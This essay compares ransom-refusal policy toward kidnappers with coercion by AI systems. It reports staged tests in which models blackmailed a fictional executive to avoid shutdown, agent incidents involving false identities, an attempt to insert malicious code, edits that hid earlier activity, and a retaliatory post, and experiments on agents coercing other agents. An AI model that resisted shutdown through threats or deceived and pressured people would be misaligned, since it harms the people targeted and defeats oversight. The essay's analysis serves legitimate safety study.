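# How coercive AI systems differ from kidnappers and ransomware gangs, and what that means for refusing to concede

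## Why refusing ransom is supposed to work, and what the kidnapping record shows

A no-concessions policy is a standing, publicly announced rule against giving anything of value to get a threat withdrawn. Governments have adopted such rules against kidnappers, and some firms have adopted them against ransomware gangs, criminals who lock a company's data and charge for the key. The theory is that people stop making threats that earn nothing. Some people now propose the same rule for coercive AI systems, meaning AI systems that themselves use threats to get something from people or other AI systems, as opposed to human extortionists who use AI as a tool. Whether refusal would work against these systems depends on why it works against people, in the cases where it does. Kidnapping offers useful evidence because some governments have claimed to refuse ransom for half a century while others have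 paid, and researchers have collected data on what followed.

The American no-concessions rule dates from March 1973, when members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took diplomats hostage in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of the man who had shot Senator Robert Kennedy. Asked about the demands at a press conference, President Nixon said the United States would not give in to blackmail. Hours later the gunmen killed two Americans and a Belgian. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation, recounts how Nixon's answer became general policy without any study of the alternatives. When guerrillas began kidnapping American diplomats in Latin America in 1969, Washington's main aims had been to make the host government take responsibility and to keep the United States out of the bargaining,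 not to deter kidnappings.

### Threats, offers and concessions

Someone making a threat says they will leave the listener worse off than they would otherwise be unless the listener meets a demand, while someone making an offer says they will leave the listener better off than they would otherwise be if the listener grants a request. A kidnapper who promises to send a hostage home for $1 million is making a threat, though it may sound like an offer, because the family had its relative before he came along. A stranger who had no part in the crime is making an offer if he asks for a reward for saying where the hostage is. People sometimes blur this distinction on purpose. In 1970, when Uruguayan guerrillas held the American public safety adviser Dan Mitrione, US officials considered paying a ransom thinly disguised as a reward for information, according to Jenkins.

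A concession is anything the threatened party gives up to end a threat, such as money, access, a prisoner or, if the coercer is an AI system, perhaps a planned shutdown. The White House's *Directive on United States Nationals Taken Hostage Abroad and Personnel Recovery Efforts* (2015) counted ransom, prisoner releases and policy changes as concessions but let officials communicate with captors, so a no-concessions policy need not forbid talking. However, the Congressional Research Service (2015) noted the concern that hostage-takers gain prestige and recruits merely from contact with government representatives.

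Dani Gilbert, a political scientist, disputes that the United States has such a policy. In CSIS's *Biden's Hostage Diplomacy, Explained*, she argues that there is only a narrow ban on paying ransoms to designated terrorist organisations, and that RAND, the think tank New America and the Obama administration all mistook it for a general rule. Her claim is hard to reconcile with the 2015 directive, whose wording covers any individual or group holding Americans. It is stronger as a description of practice, and the kidnapping data below partly support it.

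There are two ways to discourage a kidnapper. Deterrence by denial means making sure the act earns nothing, for example by refusing ransom. Deterrence by punishment means penalizing whoever commits the act, as when police hunt down a gang and courts jail its members. The 2015 directive called for both. Jason Rezaian, a journalist whom Iran once imprisoned, told Northam (2024) that the public argument over prisoner swaps focuses too much on the reward. He thinks governments that seize foreigners already have their incentive, and that the useful question is how to penalize them more heavily.

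### The kidnapper's calculation

The standard model comes from Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*. As Sandler and Arce (2003) summarise it in *Terrorism & game theory*, a government first decides how much to spend on protection, which fixes the odds that a hostage-taking fails on the ground. The terrorists then weigh their chances and go ahead if their expected payoff is positive. A simpler inequality keeps the core of the idea. A threat pays when

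qR + b > c + sF

Here q is the payment rate, meaning the share of threatened parties who concede, openly or in secret, and R is the ransom. The side benefit b is whatever the coercer gains from making or carrying out the threat even when the victim refuses, such as publicity. The cost of the attempt is c, the chance of being caught is s, and the penalty is F.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ransom (R) is 100, the side benefit (b) is 5, the cost of the attempt (c) is 10, the chance of capture (s) is 0.3 and the penalty (F) is 100. The kidnapper's expected costs are 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 40. The side benefit covers 5 of that, so ransoms must bring in 35 on average, which takes a payment rate of 35 percent. Making threats is profitable above this break-even rate, which in general equals (c + sF − b) / R.

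If half of all families pay, the kidnapper expects 55 against costs of 40 and carries on. If one family in five pays, he expects 25 and loses 15 on each attempt. Refusal can therefore deter kidnappers even though some victims will always pay. But on these numbers, a campaign that cuts the payment rate from 90 percent to 40 percent deters nobody, even though it persuades more than half of the payers to stop.

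Real kidnappers do not all face the same costs, so the effect across a whole country should be more gradual than this, with each fall in the payment rate making kidnapping unprofitable for a few more of them. A kidnapper also acts on the payment rate he believes in, which may lag well behind the true one. He also sets the ransom. If he can find victims who will pay 200, the break-even rate drops to 17.5 percent, and a few rich payers make up for many refusals. According to Jenkins, the Tupamaros, Uruguay's urban guerrillas, needed roughly 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while guerrillas in Argentina could get that much or more from a single kidnapping.

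### What the theory takes for granted

According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge of refusal will stop hostage-taking only if the terrorists believe it, each side knows the other's payoffs, the terrorists gain only from having their demands met, and protective spending is high enough to make raids fail. They call each of these conditions suspect in practice. When the conditions are rearranged around the inequality to cover other coercers as well, the theory rests on four: punishment, repetition, a need for cash, and harm that the victim can bear.

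In the example, the expected penalty makes up 30 of the 40 units of cost, so a coercer whom nobody could catch or penalise would need far fewer payers.

Repetition matters because a refusal comes too late to prevent the kidnapping that prompted it. When a family or government refuses, it lowers the payment rate that future kidnappers expect, whether they are the same gang or another that has read the news. Sandler and Arce describe an early model in which terrorists base their expectations on what governments conceded in the past. In a one-shot interaction, which neither side expects to repeat, nobody can earn a reputation, so refusing has only drawbacks.

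The side benefit, b, stays small when the coercer needs cash or something else that only the victim can hand over. If b alone exceeds c + sF, the threat is worth making even if no victim ever pays.

The need for the harm to be bearable is harder to see in the inequality because it is part of q. A government can announce that it will never pay, but once someone holds a sufficiently important hostage, the expected harm from refusing may exceed the harm from giving in. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent because it looks best when announced but is no longer the best choice once such a hostage is taken. A kidnapper who foresees this will target a hostage the government cannot bear to lose. Sandler and Arce cite Israel, which prepared in 1974 to trade prisoners for the schoolchildren whom gunmen had seized in Maalot, despite its reputation for refusing to concede. The remedy is commitment,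 a step that penalizes or prevents later departures from an announced policy. They mention a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty on officials who give in. The amount of harm at stake can also reverse a policy, as it did with airliners. Governments met hijackers' demands to protect passengers until the attacks of September 11, 2001.

### What 356 kidnappings show

When RAND first looked for evidence in the early 1970s, South America offered a rough comparison. Brazil released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, met the demands for the Japanese consul general in early 1970, then released 40 prisoners for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss ambassador. The governments of Uruguay and Argentina refused to make concessions, though companies in Argentina paid, and the guerrillas there turned to company executives. Kidnappings continued in all three countries, and by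 the mid-1970s they had declined in all three. All three countries had cracked down and broken up the kidnapping groups, often by brutal means that Jenkins does not endorse. Brazil reportedly arrested 8,000 people around the time of the Swiss ambassador's abduction. Three countries under that sort of government are weak evidence for a general rule, but there is no sign in these cases that the policy on concessions determined the outcome.

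Jenkins's 2018 review uses the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database, which lists 356 kidnappings of US nationals between January 1970 and December 2016, or about eight a year: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 after that. The US policy of refusing ransom, introduced in 1973, had no visible effect on these counts, but a series that begins only three years earlier could hardly show one. Americans were kidnapped more than any other nationality. Britons, whose government also refuses to pay, came second with 149, while France and Germany, which reportedly pay, had 143 and 108. Jenkins warns that these raw counts may only reflect how many Americans and Britons are abroad.

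He says refusal may fail to deter kidnappers because they may not know the policy, may not believe it, or may not care about it.

Ignorance of American policy probably explains the fewest cases. Remote tribal groups, or individuals acting alone, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings, and they are unlikely to have known the policy. Better informed kidnappers might still misread it, because few of its distinctions are obvious to outsiders. The United States refuses ransom to terrorists but exchanges prisoners with wartime enemies, lets other governments concede on behalf of American hostages and does not stop families from paying.

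Kidnappers have had many reasons to doubt governments that say they will not make concessions. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope that Iran would get hostages released in Lebanon. The captors freed some hostages but took others, so they still had people to trade. In 2014 an al-Qaeda affiliate in Syria freed the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after Qatar intervened. Many people assumed that a ransom had been paid, though everyone involved denied it. Jessica Davis and Alex Wilner (2022) reviewed 20 countries and found that public statements on ransom often differ from private practice, according to the abstract republished by the training firm Insight Threat Intelligence. A legal ban doesn't guarantee refusal either, because families can pay in secret, which rewards the kidnapper just as much. Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments,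 and Briggs (2022) reports in *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* that families there told the authorities less about kidnappings as a result.

Jenkins thinks the most important of his reasons is kidnappers' indifference to a government's refusal. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the kidnappings. Most of these perpetrators seem to have been criminal gangs that wanted cash and did not care whether it came from a government, an employer or a family. Other kidnappers make their demands on a third government, or want things they can get despite a refusal, such as publicity, a shield against air strikes or status among rival groups.

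These three failures affect different parts of the calculation. A kidnapper who hasn't heard of the policy, or doesn't believe it, overestimates q, and a clearer or more binding announcement might correct that estimate. But an announcement won't deter a kidnapper who has another payer in mind or whose side benefit covers his costs.

Refusal had little visible effect on kidnapping, and Jenkins concludes that the fate of the kidnappers matters most. Kidnappings decline where police catch the kidnappers, courts punish them and their gangs fall apart. His best example is the United States. American families routinely pay when criminals kidnap a relative inside the country, often with help from the FBI, yet ransom kidnapping there is uncommon because kidnappers expect arrest and a long sentence. Briggs largely agrees. She thinks nobody can prove that British and American refusal has discouraged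 hostage-taking, and she regards effective law and order as the best counter to it.

This finding is ambiguous, because a gang that the army has destroyed takes no more hostages whether or not fear of punishment would have stopped it. The South American cases look more like removal than deterrence, whereas the American domestic case looks like deterrence. The difference matters for fanatical groups, as the statistical work described below suggests.

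Two other studies asked whether kidnappers choose victims by nationality, as they should if they respond to each government's ransom policy. *Held Hostage* (Loertscher and Milton, 2015), from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, used 7,048 incidents from the Global Terrorism Database for 1970 to 2013 and a new dataset of 1,485 observations on Westerners taken since 2001. Jihadist kidnappings of the most affected nationalities rose roughly together between 2010 and 2014, whatever their governments' reputation for paying. Loertscher and Milton conclude that nationality does not appear to influence who gets taken, and that many victims were taken because of where they happened to be. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) counted 1,185 Western hostages since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons, and also found no clear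 link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Policy does seem to matter after capture. Jihadist groups freed 81 percent of their hostages from European Union countries other than Britain, but only 25 percent of the Americans and 33 percent of the Britons, though special hostility to those two countries may account for part of the gap.

### Evidence that paying encourages more kidnapping

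The main evidence on the other side is statistical. In *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) tested a US Treasury official's claim that hostage-takers had learned to avoid Americans and Britons. They sorted countries into three groups: the United States and Britain; the European Union without Britain; and ten "concessionaires", whose governments reportedly pay ransoms, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Canada.

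They applied a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model to each cohort to test whether kidnappings settled at a higher level after terrorists had won concessions. The model treats the number of kidnappings in a period as a random count around an underlying rate, using the Poisson distribution because it is the usual choice for rare events, and estimates when that rate shifted and by how much. These negotiation successes encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, depending on the cohort. Over the longer span from 1978 to 2013, the figure was 26 to 57 percent.

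Jenkins, who had access to the details, reports that the median kidnapping rate rose by 80 percent for the European Union after 2006 and by 72 percent for the countries that made concessions after 2008. The authors credit the United States and Britain with averting an 87 percent increase by holding to their policy. They do not claim that refusal made Americans safe, since terrorists would still kidnap them out of grievance and for media attention.

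Between 2001 and 2013, kidnappers obtained concessions in 10.7 percent of cases involving Americans and 10.4 percent of those involving Britons, compared with 23.8 percent of cases involving citizens of countries thought to make concessions. The American and British rates were above zero despite those governments' policies of refusal, either because officials broke the rule or because someone else conceded. The comparison is therefore between a low concession rate and a moderately low one. If a gap of 13 percentage points really produced differences of 70 or 80 percent in the rate of kidnapping, kidnappers must be quite sensitive to their chances of winning a concession.

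Ransom payments may explain the rise in European victims, but geography could also explain it. Jenkins notes that al-Qaeda's kidnappers took a number of the victims of those years in former French North Africa, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons. A group that expands in such a region will kidnap more Europeans whether or not their governments pay. A changepoint model can date a shift in the kidnapping rate, but the date alone does not identify the cause.

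Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not curb kidnappings, which they attribute to the dominance of religious fundamentalist groups during the period studied. People who welcome martyrdom are less deterred by the risk of death. This result narrows Jenkins's finding that kidnappings fall when the authorities break up a gang, but does not refute it. When kidnappers do not fear the penalty, the authorities have to remove them rather than rely on deterrence.

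Newer work has mostly examined a related question, whether ransom funds violence. Tim Lohse and Andreas Nyga (2025), as summarised in Insight Threat Intelligence's *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, compared attacks by two jihadist groups in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. They used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group that received a ransom with the change over the same weeks in a group that did not. After two ransoms to JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the region, the number or intensity of attacks rose within about 90 days. But two payments are a very small sample, Lohse and Nyga could not rule out other sources of money, and they measured attacks, not kidnappings. The Africanists' *Kidnapping in the Sahel has become an industry* reports an estimated $125 million in European payments to al-Qaeda and its affiliates in the region between 2008 and 2014, and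 an alleged $50 million from the United Arab Emirates in October 2025. These figures are consistent with the view that payment sustains the trade, but they cannot show how many kidnappings there would have been without the money. The work of 2024 to 2026 still seems to lack a direct test of whether refusal deters kidnapping.

### How both findings can be right

Jenkins found that kidnappings of Americans did not fall, so he had no decline to credit to refusal. Brandt and colleagues estimated how many kidnappings there would have been had Washington conceded more often, and found that concessions bring more. These findings can both be true, because refusal can keep kidnappings below what they would otherwise have been even if the number stays flat or rises. Jenkins accepts this as a possible reading of his own data.

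He also says, while admitting he is unsure, that the evidence that paying encourages kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters it. Part of the reason is that the effects of concessions are easier to study. A concession has a date and a recipient, so researchers can look at what the recipient does next. In Brazil, for example, the number of prisoners exchanged for a diplomat rose from 15 to 40 to 70 in little over a year. Researchers can't directly observe the kidnappings that a refusal prevents, so they have to look for a fall in the number of cases. With about eight American cases a year, even a sizeable effect could be hard to distinguish from random variation.

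Refusing ransom also looks like a failure when many kidnappers have motives besides money. Concessions attract people who kidnap for money, and refusal can at best keep those people out. Others will still kidnap for publicity or revenge, so the number of kidnappings never falls to zero.

A single government also can't change the payment rate very much. Suppose kidnappers are paid for a quarter of other Western hostages but never for Americans, who made up about a fifth of the hostages in New America's count. A gang that takes whichever Westerner it comes across can then expect to be paid for 20 percent of its hostages instead of 25 percent. The small deterrent effect of the American refusal is spread over every nationality, so comparing Americans with Germans will not detect it. A country that refuses alone gets the benefit for its own citizens only if kidnappers can tell their victims apart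 beforehand and choose accordingly. Brandt and colleagues need that to be true of many kidnappers, but Loertscher and Milton found little sign of it.

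## What coercion by AI systems has looked like so far

When a criminal uses a language model to pick victims and write demands, the criminal is still the one making the threat. He wants money, the police can arrest him, and the kidnapper's calculation applies to him, except that software may make each attempt cheaper. For the kidnapper whose break-even payment rate was 35 percent, cutting the cost of an attempt from 10 to 2 would lower that rate to 27 percent, so more victims would have to refuse before he gave up.

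The evidence about coercive AI systems comes from staged tests and from a few incidents in 2026. In the tests, researchers give a model a motive and a means to coerce someone, then record what it does. Models have made unmistakable threats in these tests, but only against fictional people. In the incidents, AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) put pressure on real people, though it is doubtful that this pressure amounted to threats.

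### The blackmail tests of 2025

The best-known tests began with the system card for Claude 4, the safety report that the AI company Anthropic issued with those models in 2025. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of an email account at a fictional company. From the emails, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It wrote to him that if he went ahead, it would send details of the affair to several people, including the board. "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential," it added. The message was a threat, even though that sentence is worded like an offer, and the concession the model demanded was that he cancel the shutdown.

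Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, also from 2025, extended the test to 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. Each model played "Alex", an assistant that monitored the company's email and could send messages without human approval. In one version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, and the executive was about to replace it with a system that had the opposite agenda. In another, Alex had no assigned goal, and the replacement had the same priorities but performed better. For ten of the models, the table gives the share of 100 runs in which the model resorted to blackmail.

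| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

People also quote a rate of 84 percent for Claude Opus 4. That figure comes from the system card, for a version of the scenario in which, according to the emails, the replacement shared the model's values. The most comparable figure in the larger study is therefore 86 percent, not 96.

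The models resorted to blackmail under different conditions. GPT-4.1 blackmailed the executive in four out of five runs when it had a goal to defend, but never when it faced replacement alone. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive nearly as often without an assigned goal. When Anthropic removed both the replacement and the conflict of goals, no model blackmailed anyone.

Some of the hostile messages exposed the executive's affair rather than threatening to. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 posed as an automated security system and wrote to his wife, so that the crisis at home would distract him from the shutdown. In another, Gemini 2.5 Flash announced the affair to all employees. Neither model asked the executive for anything, since exposing him might stop the shutdown whether or not he agreed to it. Refusing to concede would have no effect on this kind of attack.

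Anthropic built the scenario to leave the models few alternatives to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and the rest of the board were out of reach, and that anyone who took over his job would make the same decision. Anthropic's researchers also revised the prompts repeatedly to make two of the Claude models misbehave more often. The 96 percent is therefore one model's blackmail rate in a situation designed to produce blackmail, and is weak evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. Anthropic adds that placing the important emails close together may have made the models more likely to use them, and said at the time that it knew of no such blackmail in real use.

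The tests may also understate the problem. In one variant, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic treats this result with caution because a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its behaviour. Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent when it was explicitly instructed not to use personal affairs as leverage.

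The tests also cannot show whether a rule against conceding to blackmail would have deterred the models. The main experiments varied the models' motive for making a threat, but not the executive's willingness to give in, and nobody told the models that the company had such a rule.

### Anthropic's explanation, and its later results

In 2026 Anthropic traced the origin of the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* says the company first considered whether its own later training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The company now believes that the behaviour came mostly from pre-training, when a model learns from a vast body of text, and that safety training failed to discourage it. Nearly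 all of that safety training had consisted of chat conversations, and the lessons did not carry over to a model working on its own with an email account.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of this account, is more tentative about the role of stories. It suggests that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it has learned to expect of an AI in such a story, "most likely" from science fiction. The paper offers two pieces of evidence. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it had left the character that safety training gave it. And training a model on invented stories about AIs behaving well, none of them specifically about blackmail, reduced its misconduct. Both results fit the explanation,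 but improving a model with good stories doesn't quite show that bad ones caused its misconduct.

Training a model on examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined an opportunity much like the one in the blackmail test. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the transcripts also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. In a separate experiment, training on positive stories and documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

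Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, down from 96 percent, but the company is reporting on its own models with its own test. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had also trained on scenarios resembling the test, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5 did. They describe Opus 4.5's score of zero as a result on their current tests, not a guarantee.

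Later models may also recognise the scenario, since they may have read about the blackmail study in pre-training. Claude Opus 4 behaved far better when it stated that it was in a test. A perfect score on a famous test is therefore weaker evidence than the same score on an unfamiliar one. The improvement still counts as evidence, though, because Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pre-trained before the study was published, and training had real effects in these models, which could not have known the scenario.

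Success against blackmail does not solve the wider problem either. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used for monitoring AI and coached whistleblowers.

### Pressure on real people

Both incidents below happened in open-source software projects, where anyone can propose a change to the code and a maintainer decides whether to accept it. An agent trying to get its change accepted therefore has to persuade a particular person.

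The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found the first incident while testing how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems on 28 July 2026. They had run the challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

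In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

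AISI describes this as deception and social engineering, which means manipulating people into lowering their guard. The false identities misled the maintainer about who was asking and how many people agreed, but AISI reports no threat of harm if the maintainer refused. So this was pressure rather than coercion in the sense of the blackmail tests, and a rule against conceding to threats would not have covered it. A reviewer who examined the code stopped the agent.

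The causes AISI describes still resemble those in the blackmail tests. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by exceeding its remit. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards transgression, and Anthropic's scenario did this deliberately by closing off other options. However, some agents exceeded their remit even when they had what they needed for the intended solution. AISI had also allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given no specific instruction against social engineering. It doesn't yet know when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how likely the same behaviour would be elsewhere.

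An earlier case came closer to coercion. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of blog posts by Scott Shambaugh from February 2026, describes how an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun published a post of about 1,100 words criticising him by name after he rejected its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. The project requires a human to take part in new contributions, and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on. Willison (2026), a software developer, also described the rejected change and the agent's reply on 12 February, which supports Shambaugh's account of the sequence.

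Shambaugh regards the post as an attempt to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting the code. It looks more like retaliation than a threat, because the agent published the post after he had refused, and he does not report that the agent warned him beforehand or offered to take it down in return for approval. But the post could still act as a threat, since someone who has just been attacked this way may reasonably expect another attack if he keeps refusing, and other maintainers who read about it may expect the same if they refuse.

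Despite the pressure, the maintainers left the code out, and they later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having anyway. But refusing had a downside. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had followed a link directly to the agent's blog.

It remains uncertain whether the attack was the owner's idea or the agent's. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for operating AI agents that keeps a description of each agent's personality in a file that both the owner and the agent can edit. Shambaugh reasons that either the owner had told the agent to hit back at people who crossed it, or the behaviour grew out of harmless instructions. He later obtained the agent's activity record, which showed 59 hours of continuous work, with the attack 8 hours in. Shambaugh takes this as good evidence that the agent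 was acting on its own at the time. The record is good evidence that nobody was typing each message, but an owner could have written an instruction to retaliate days earlier.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". He said he wanted to find out whether an autonomous agent could contribute to open-source projects. The AI Incident Database's *Report 6871* (2026) keeps the word "allegedly" in its title for the incident. Whether the owner ordered the attack matters a good deal for a policy on threats, though Shambaugh thinks the owner's role matters less than people suppose, because either answer is bad news. If the owner did order it, he was a person using AI as a tool, and someone who found him could hold him responsible, but if he did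 not, the agent itself chose to punish a refusal.

### How often the target gives way

Both maintainers refused to concede, and the executive in the blackmail tests was fictional, so this evidence doesn't show how often targets give in. Measurements of that come from tests in which the target is another AI agent. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) believe their study, *Inter-Agent Influence*, is the first to look specifically at coercion between agents.

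In three of the settings Smith and colleagues used, one agent asked another to approve something the reviewer had grounds to reject: a data-handling proposal subject to privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a research report that departed from its registered plan. The researchers told the requesting agent to win approval by coercion and gave it tools that could disrupt the reviewer's work or expose a named person to financial and reputational harm. The reviewer saw the effects as system alerts, which made the threats credible.

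The requesting agents used these tools to impose a penalty in 65 percent of the coercion transcripts, made a conditional threat in 54 percent, and escalated the pressure in 44 percent. Three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6, made threats in nearly every transcript and used a tool that raised the risk to the named person in 64 to 91 percent of them. Claude models almost never threatened anyone in these settings, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the assignment 95 percent of the time.

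When the agent attempted coercion and followed its other instructions, the approval rate was about 15 percentage points higher than in runs without such an attempt. Across all runs in which it was told to coerce, including those in which it refused, the increase was just under 6 points. Agents told to deceive achieved much larger gains of 36 and 31 points on the same two measures. All these gains are somewhat inflated because agents told to coerce or deceive could keep trying after a rejection, while the others had to stop.

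Coercion had a small effect, and the threats may have contributed little to it. Kimi K2.6 made threats in 98 percent of its transcripts and won approval in 18 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 hardly ever made threats and also won approval in 18 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Grok 4.20 made threats every time and won approval in only 13 and 12 percent. When reviewers approved a request after a threat, they never gave the threat as their reason. When they rejected one, they usually identified the coercion and said it had no bearing on their decision. The accompanying arguments alone may have won the approvals. Smith and colleagues offer another explanation, drawn from the study of human conflict: the arguments let reviewers give in to the threats without appearing to back down.

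Coercion worked better and did more damage in a setting where neither agent had authority over the other. Two agents negotiated a meeting time for their users, and one had orders to get its preferred slot. It succeeded in 53.5 percent of runs when it used coercion and 2.7 percent when it negotiated fairly. But 44.7 percent of the coercive runs ended with no meeting, which was worse for both sides, though a shorter limit on these conversations probably raised that share. Perhaps the reviewers held firm because they had a written policy to apply, while an agent arranging a meeting had only preferences. The study did not test that explanation directly.

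These results can't be used as a human payment rate, because the reviewers had no marriages or reputations to lose. The coercing agents were also following orders, so the study measures what models can do when told to coerce, not how often they would choose to. Smith and colleagues also say their set-up assumed poorly designed oversight, which they don't consider especially realistic where the stakes are high.

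In none of the cases described here is an AI system confirmed to have extracted a major concession from a person by making a threat of its own. That is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because people who give in may hide it. Families have paid kidnappers in secret, and an executive who cancelled an AI system's shutdown to keep an affair quiet would also have reason to tell nobody.

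## The case for refusing every AI threat

Refusing to pay a ransom can only influence later kidnappers, so the case for it depends on repetition. Some people who favour refusing AI threats have an argument that works without repetition. If a coercer can tell in advance that its target would refuse, it has no reason to make even a first threat. Such a coercer would replace the kidnapper's payment rate q, an average over many victims, with a forecast of whether this particular target will concede.

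The argument comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between its options. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates it with a puzzle called the Mechanical Blackmail.

### The Mechanical Blackmail

A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once she starts the program, it automatically sends the victim a letter, and she cannot stop it. Only the victim can, by wiring her $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and her predictions are always right. Should a victim who has received the letter pay?

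An agent following causal decision theory compares what each option would cause. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) summarises the rule as "choose the action with the best causal effect". The blackmailer's program is already running, and nothing the victim does now can change that. She loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so she pays. She also pays if she follows evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. A blackmailer who knows that the victim reasons in either way can safely start the program.

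Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory, in which the agent asks what would happen if her decision procedure produced a different answer, including in other people's models of it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum although neither affects the other. An accurate prediction matches the victim's choice in the same way. If she would pay, the blackmailer foresees this and sends the letter, and the victim loses $1,000. If she would refuse, the blackmailer foresees that too and sends no letter, because starting the program would cost the blackmailer $1,000,000 and earn nothing. The victim then loses nothing, even if the two have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

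The predictions don't have to be perfect. The table shows the victim's expected loss if the blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer.

| Victim's disposition | No errors | Error rate of 0.09% | Error rate of 0.11% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | $0 | $900 | $1,100 |

Refusing is the better policy as long as the error rate stays below 0.1 percent, the ratio of the demand to the harm. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011 percent as a rate at which the victim should pay, apparently a slip for 0.11.) If publication would cost the victim only $10,000, refusing would be better at any error rate below 10 percent. The greater the harm relative to the demand, the more accurate the coercer's predictions have to be for refusing to be better.

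Much of the dispute between these theories makes no difference to a government writing a policy. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that followers of the other two theories would pay for a chance to bind themselves to refuse before any blackmail letter arrived. All three theories therefore favour adopting a binding rule of refusal in advance, if the coercer predicts well enough. They disagree about what a victim should do if she receives the letter without having bound herself. Yudkowsky and Soares say she should refuse even when she knows the blackmailer has predicted wrongly, because a disposition to give in at that point attracts blackmail.

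They expect readers to find this odd. They argue that agents who refuse do better on average, but they claim this only for "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves. They have no formal definition of fairness. The argument is also hard to use in practice, because a minister facing a real threat would have to justify a certain loss by pointing to threats that never came.

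### Whether an AI coercer would resemble the blackmailer

The blackmailer in the puzzle predicts accurately, loses heavily if the victim refuses, and decides only after studying the victim. An AI coercer might differ in any of these ways.

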